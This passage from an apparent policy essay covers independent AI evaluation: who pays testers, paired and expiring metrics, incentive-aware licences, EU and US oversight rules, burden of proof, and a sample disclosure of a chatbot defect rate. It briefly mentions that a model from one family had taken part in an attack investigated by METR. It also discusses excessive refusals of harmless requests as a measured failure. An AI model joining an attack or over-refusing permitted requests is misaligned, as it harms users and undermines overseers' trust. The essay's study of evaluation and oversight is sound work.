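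However, *access is not evidence*, to quote the title of a Brookings article (2026). An auditor who works in the company's office and has every record could still use a poor definition of harm or count 1,000 conversations from 50 templates as 1,000 independent tests, and access does little to show that the grader's judgments are correct.

The tester needs protection too, because a company that receives hidden test questions through its own servers can store them and use them for tuning, and then the test is no longer held out. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that access arrangements have focused on protecting the company's secrets, and that without privacy for evaluators, their independence and results are hard to trust.

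### Who chooses and pays the tester

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates companies' control over testing when it says that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests that companies run or testers they select. Transluce tested several companies' models from outside. But a tester that wants internal records usually needs the company's permission, and the company can refuse the next request.

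An investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how extensive this dependence can be. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. METR also used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Neither fact shows that METR's findings are wrong, but a regulator that wanted to repeat the investigation without OpenAI's help would need a large budget for a single incident.

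Accounting has struggled with auditors' conflicts of interest for much longer. Arthur Andersen earned more from Enron in 2000 for consulting and other services than for auditing its accounts, and it approved accounts that concealed huge debts. Congress responded by creating a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation. They also propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or other evaluation organisations that would gain from more demand for audits, but they also know first-hand what companies refuse to show.

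Other proposals focus on funding. The Federation's proposed clearinghouse would provide accreditation and funding. The forum post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* favours non-profit auditors funded by a mix of companies, governments and donors, so that an auditor could survive losing any one of them. Under its proposal, companies would submit a model at least a week before release. A week is enough time for an automated test, but probably not for a small team to grade thousands of replies by hand.

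A regulator could go further by choosing the tester and paying it from a levy on all developers. This removes the company's influence over the tester's income, although testers and developers still have other ties because the field is small. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the field's independence and the state of its science, and changing who pays can't fix the science.

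### Several metrics with expiry dates

Outside testers still have to decide what to measure. The article in Issues in Science and Technology that calls for evaluation frameworks to expire also proposes "metrics pluralism", the use of several measures that limit one another and are never combined into one score. For hiring software, these might be accuracy, equal selection rates across groups, and stable performance with applicants from different places and periods.

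Regulators can make some kinds of gaming harder by requiring paired measures. If a company must report how often its model refuses harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, it can't use a good score on the dangerous ones to hide excessive refusals. Microsoft reported the refusal rate on harmless requests for Phi-3-medium.

More measures also mean more false alarms if a product has to pass all of them. Suppose a regulator uses ten independent tests, and a product that deserves to pass has a 5% chance of failing each by bad luck. It will fail at least one 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The regulator can use larger samples or treat one failure as a reason to look closer. But without any pass mark, companies will advertise whichever result suits them.

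Each test would also need regular checks that it still tracks the risk it was meant to measure. The article lists warning signs, such as scores that suddenly approach the maximum, leading models that become hard to tell apart, and test results that improve while real-world outcomes don't. Three of the four HELM Safety datasets that Stewart and colleagues examined already showed the first two signs.

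Scores from a new test can't be compared directly with scores from the test it replaced, as OpenAI's changing scores for GPT-5.3 Instant show. A regulator can preserve some continuity by running both tests on the same models before it retires the old one. The law also has to settle what happens if a test expires and nobody has a replacement. If the duty to test expires too, companies benefit from any delay in replacing the test, but if the duty remains, they may be unable to sell a product because an agency is slow.

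### Rules for companies that plan around the test

Even with a perfect grader, a list of required tests has another weakness. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study cases where a company knows its product better than the regulator, who must judge it from a limited sample of its outputs. They ask when a rule can keep every non-compliant product off the market without driving away compliant ones.

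Their main theorem is that this is possible only if any random mixture of forbidden products is itself forbidden. (Formally, the set of non-compliant distributions of evidence must be closed and convex.) Suppose a rule requires a chatbot's defect rate to stay below 4% for medical questions and below 4% for financial ones. A company has two models that each break it:

| Product | Medical defect rate | Financial defect rate | Result |
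|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6% | 0% | Fails |
| Model B | 0% | 6% | Fails |
| Each question goes to A or B at random | 3% | 3% | Passes |

The company has improved neither model. Whether it has cheated depends on the purpose of the rule. If each question goes to a random model, the public gets a 3% defect rate in both subjects. But if the company assigns each user to one model permanently, half of them face a 6% defect rate on medical questions. The example is realistic, since some companies already send requests to different models depending on the subject.

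The regulator can close this gap by requiring the two rates to add up to less than 4%. The mixture's rates add up to 6%, so it fails. But an honest company whose single model scores 3% on each subject also fails, although it met the original rule. Singh and colleagues show that closing the gap always excludes some honest products like this one when the original rule allows forbidden products to be mixed into a permitted one. Checklists usually allow such mixing, so a regulator that sets a separate limit for each harm should expect this problem.

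If a rule meets the condition, the regulator can design fees so that only compliant companies expect to profit. Each company pays to enter the market and receives a licence that caps its prices according to its test results. In one version, the licence works like a bet on every reply. Suppose the fee is $1 million, the highest acceptable defect rate is 1%, and the company chooses a stake of 0.5. Each acceptable reply multiplies the licence's value by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.99), or 1.005, and each defect multiplies it by 1 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.99), or 0.505.

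| Defects in 1,000 replies | Value of the licence |
|---|---|
| 5 | About $4.7 million |
| 10 | About $150,000 |
| 20 | About $154 |

A few lucky tests would bring large gains, but on average a company whose chatbot has a true defect rate of 1% or more would not recover the $1 million fee. It would have to pay the fee again for each attempt, which discourages it from submitting many versions until one scores well by chance.

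In one experiment, Singh and colleagues compared two programs that sort photographs of birds into land birds and water birds. One often relied on the picture's background, which the rule was meant to prevent, and its licence never earned back the 15-unit fee. The other program's licence reached the maximum of 250 units. The rest of the experiments used simulated data, and none involved a language model or a safety test.

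The scheme also assumes that companies care about expected profit, that the grader is accurate, and that the regulator's questions are representative of actual use. A price cap would have little effect on a company that gives its chatbot away to win customers. Singh and colleagues mention penalties as an alternative, which would work better for free products.

### Rules without benchmarks

Stanovsky and colleagues, who reject the comparison with crash tests, would avoid benchmarks altogether. They divide uses of AI into two tiers. High-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, legal decisions and driving, would require a human expert to oversee the system and audits of its real outputs. Lower-risk uses, such as summaries, image generation and content recommendations, would require only clear warnings or disclaimers. Officials could sort uses into tiers without keeping up with the internals of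 each model.

This removes the need for a test before release to predict later behaviour, but a grader still has to decide which real outputs were bad. It also makes safety depend on the human expert. A doctor who has seen an AI system make 200 correct suggestions in a row may not check the next one carefully, and Stanovsky and colleagues want research on how to keep experts from approving outputs without scrutiny.

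The proposal lists autonomous vehicles as high-risk and says that fully autonomous AI can't be safely deployed in that tier. A strict version of this rule would take Waymo's driverless taxis off the road, even though they crashed much less often than human drivers in the IIHS study. That evidence comes from real use, which makes it better than any benchmark.

The two tiers work best for software with one declared purpose, and a general chatbot doesn't fit neatly into either. The same product may summarise an article and later talk to a suicidal teenager. A warning label seems too weak for the second use, and a human expert can't follow every conversation to catch such cases.

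### What regulators can do now

Regulators already have some of the powers these proposals need. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself if it can't tell from the developer's documents whether the model complies, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Stan reports that the EU appointed 60 such experts in June. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale and fine its developer. It can therefore set hidden questions and choose the tester, but it still has to find enough skilled people.

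California relies more on the companies. Its Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to design and publish their own methods for managing catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the law a critical first step that will produce evidence for later rules. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law lacks a robust requirement for third-party verification. Because the law focuses on catastrophes, it also doesn't require a company to justify its defect rate for, say, advice about medicines.

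Two further Californian bills would bring in outside testers. SB 813, which the legislature passed in August 2026, would require the state to certify independent organisations to test advanced models by January 2028. The more recent Assure Act, described in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026), would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

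At the federal level, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is non-binding. The US government also evaluates advanced models before release, under a framework that it has kept largely secret. It released 132 pages of records after a campaign group sued, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they disclosed very little. Keeping the questions secret makes a test harder to tune for, but the public can't judge what a pass means if the definitions and thresholds are secret too.

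Members of Congress have put forward three main bills on advanced AI, none of which was law on 4 December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who would test | What the government could do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards and block a release | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse to approve a model's release | Proposed in the Senate |
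| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Proposed in the House |

The SAFE AI Act would largely avoid the problem of companies paying their own testers, but most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. The other two bills would have to specify who selects and pays the verification organisations. In a letter to the Senate that ARI (2026) published, a coalition asks for mandatory, independent audits with government-set standards. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

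Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing American laws on public procurement, performance measurement and evidence-based policy already provide the authority for rigorous and continuing evaluation, so agencies may not need to wait for new laws. For example, a health department buying a chatbot could require in the contract that the supplier have it tested on new questions every six months. This would cover only products that the government buys, but the supplier might offer the results to other customers.

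### How much proof to demand

Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks. They are responding to opponents of new rules, who often say that governments should wait for strong evidence of harm. They point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for evidence to delay regulation. They still want evidence, and think AI regulation should first aim to find and study risks. Their case is strongest where companies hold the evidence, because a regulator that needs proof of harm before it can request the records containing that proof may never get it.

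Despite the historical cases, a demand for evidence can be reasonable, because rules based on weak evidence can cost a lot and achieve little. New York City's law on hiring software has led few employers to publish an audit, and nobody has shown that it reduced discrimination. Singer and colleagues warn that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, though they add that delay may leave the public exposed.

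Part of the disagreement is about the cost of being wrong. A rule is worth having, on average, if

*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *e* is the share of the harm that the rule would prevent, *H* is the size of the harm and *C* is the cost of the rule. Suppose a rule costs $10 million and the possible harm is $200 million. If the rule would prevent all of the harm, a 5% chance that the danger is real is enough to justify it. If it would prevent only a tenth, the chance has to be above 50%. Casper and colleagues are therefore right that a government can have good reason to act on weak evidence of danger. Their critics are right to ask for evidence that the rule would work.

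The burden of proof should also differ between showing danger and showing safety, because reaching the same level of confidence takes different amounts of testing. Suppose the law allows a defect rate of at most 0.1%. If a regulator finds five confirmed defects in 1,000 random tests, it has a strong case, because a chatbot at the limit would produce at least that many only about 0.4% of the time. A company would need about 3,000 tests without a defect to show with 95% confidence that its chatbot is within the limit. If those tests left out long conversations, they would show nothing about them, but the regulator's five defects would still count even if its tests had the same gap.

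Regulators can reasonably require a company that relies on a claim of safety to show that the claim is true, since the company holds the records and profits from the product. A regulator that alleges danger should have to confirm the failures it cites and let the company check them. More severe actions should require more proof. A few confirmed failures are enough to justify a demand for records, but an order to withdraw a product that millions of people use needs more evidence.

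This arrangement also burdens small companies more, because large ones can more easily pay for thousands of hand-graded replies. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original version of the FRONTIER Act set lighter or heavier duties depending on the developer's size. That protects competition, but a small company's chatbot can also tell someone a lethal dose.

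Demanding complete proof before release can also keep a safer product off the market. If regulators had required the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated before allowing any release, Waymo could hardly have collected the evidence that now favours its cars. Regulators can instead allow a limited release and extend it as the evidence grows, provided they can stop it quickly.

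### What should accompany a defect rate

A regulator has to know what a reported number means, whatever burden of proof it chooses. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, argues that imperfect evaluations are far better than policy without evidence, but that readers first need to know who ran the tests, what they did, how they did it and what they found. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post for an international network of evaluators, likewise asks evaluators to share enough information for people to understand a result and use it responsibly.

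Suppose the maker of the imaginary chatbot reports a defect rate of 0.5% for advice about medicines. A regulator could require a statement like the following invented example.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Definition | A defect is a reply that gives a dose above the licensed maximum, misses a dangerous combination of drugs, or discourages urgent care. Spelling mistakes and unnecessary refusals don't count. |
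| Sample | The tester drew 3,000 conversations at random, one per user, from about 200,000 about medicines in September 2026. It replayed the opening message of each. The sample covers only text in English, and the software that finds these conversations misses about a tenth of them. |
| Uncertainty | The tester found 15 defects in 3,000 replies, or 0.5%. The 95% confidence interval is 0.28% to 0.82%. |
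| Grader error | Two pharmacists graded every reply separately. Both saw a defect in 9 replies, and only one did in another 18. A third pharmacist counted 6 of those 18 as defects. The pharmacists also caught 94 of 100 known errors that the tester had mixed in. |
| Tuning | The company used an older medicines test 14 times during tuning and compared six release candidates on it. The released version had the lowest defect rate, 0.2%. The company had finished training before September, and the tester ran the new questions once. |
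| Tester | The regulator chose the laboratory and paid it from a levy on developers. The company could correct factual errors but could not block publication. |
| Differences from the product in use | The tester used the public app with its normal filters, but with memory switched off. It did not test voice, later replies in a conversation, or versions that other businesses have customised. |
| Expiry | The result lapses after six months, or earlier if the company changes the model, its filters or its instructions. |

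The statement lets the regulator work out several things that "0.5%" alone does not show. The chatbot gives about 1,000 defective first replies a month (0.5% of 200,000), or between 560 and 1,650 if sampling is the only source of uncertainty. The pharmacists' disagreement matters about as much, since the rate is 0.3% if only unanimous verdicts count and 0.9% if one pharmacist's objection is enough. The rate on fresh questions is also two and a half times the rate on the test the company had used for tuning.

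The largest gap is in the untested conversations. If 30% of the conversations about medicines are long, and 3% of those contain a defect in a later reply, they add 1,800 defective conversations a month to the 1,000 defective first replies. The regulator could have long conversations tested next, but it still wouldn't know how many people followed the bad advice or came to harm.

At two minutes per reply, the two pharmacists would need 200 hours in total, which a company with millions of users can afford to pay for. The greater obstacle is that a company that published all this voluntarily would look worse than a competitor that published only its 0.2% result from the older test. A regulator that wants such statements will therefore have to require them from every company that advertises a score.
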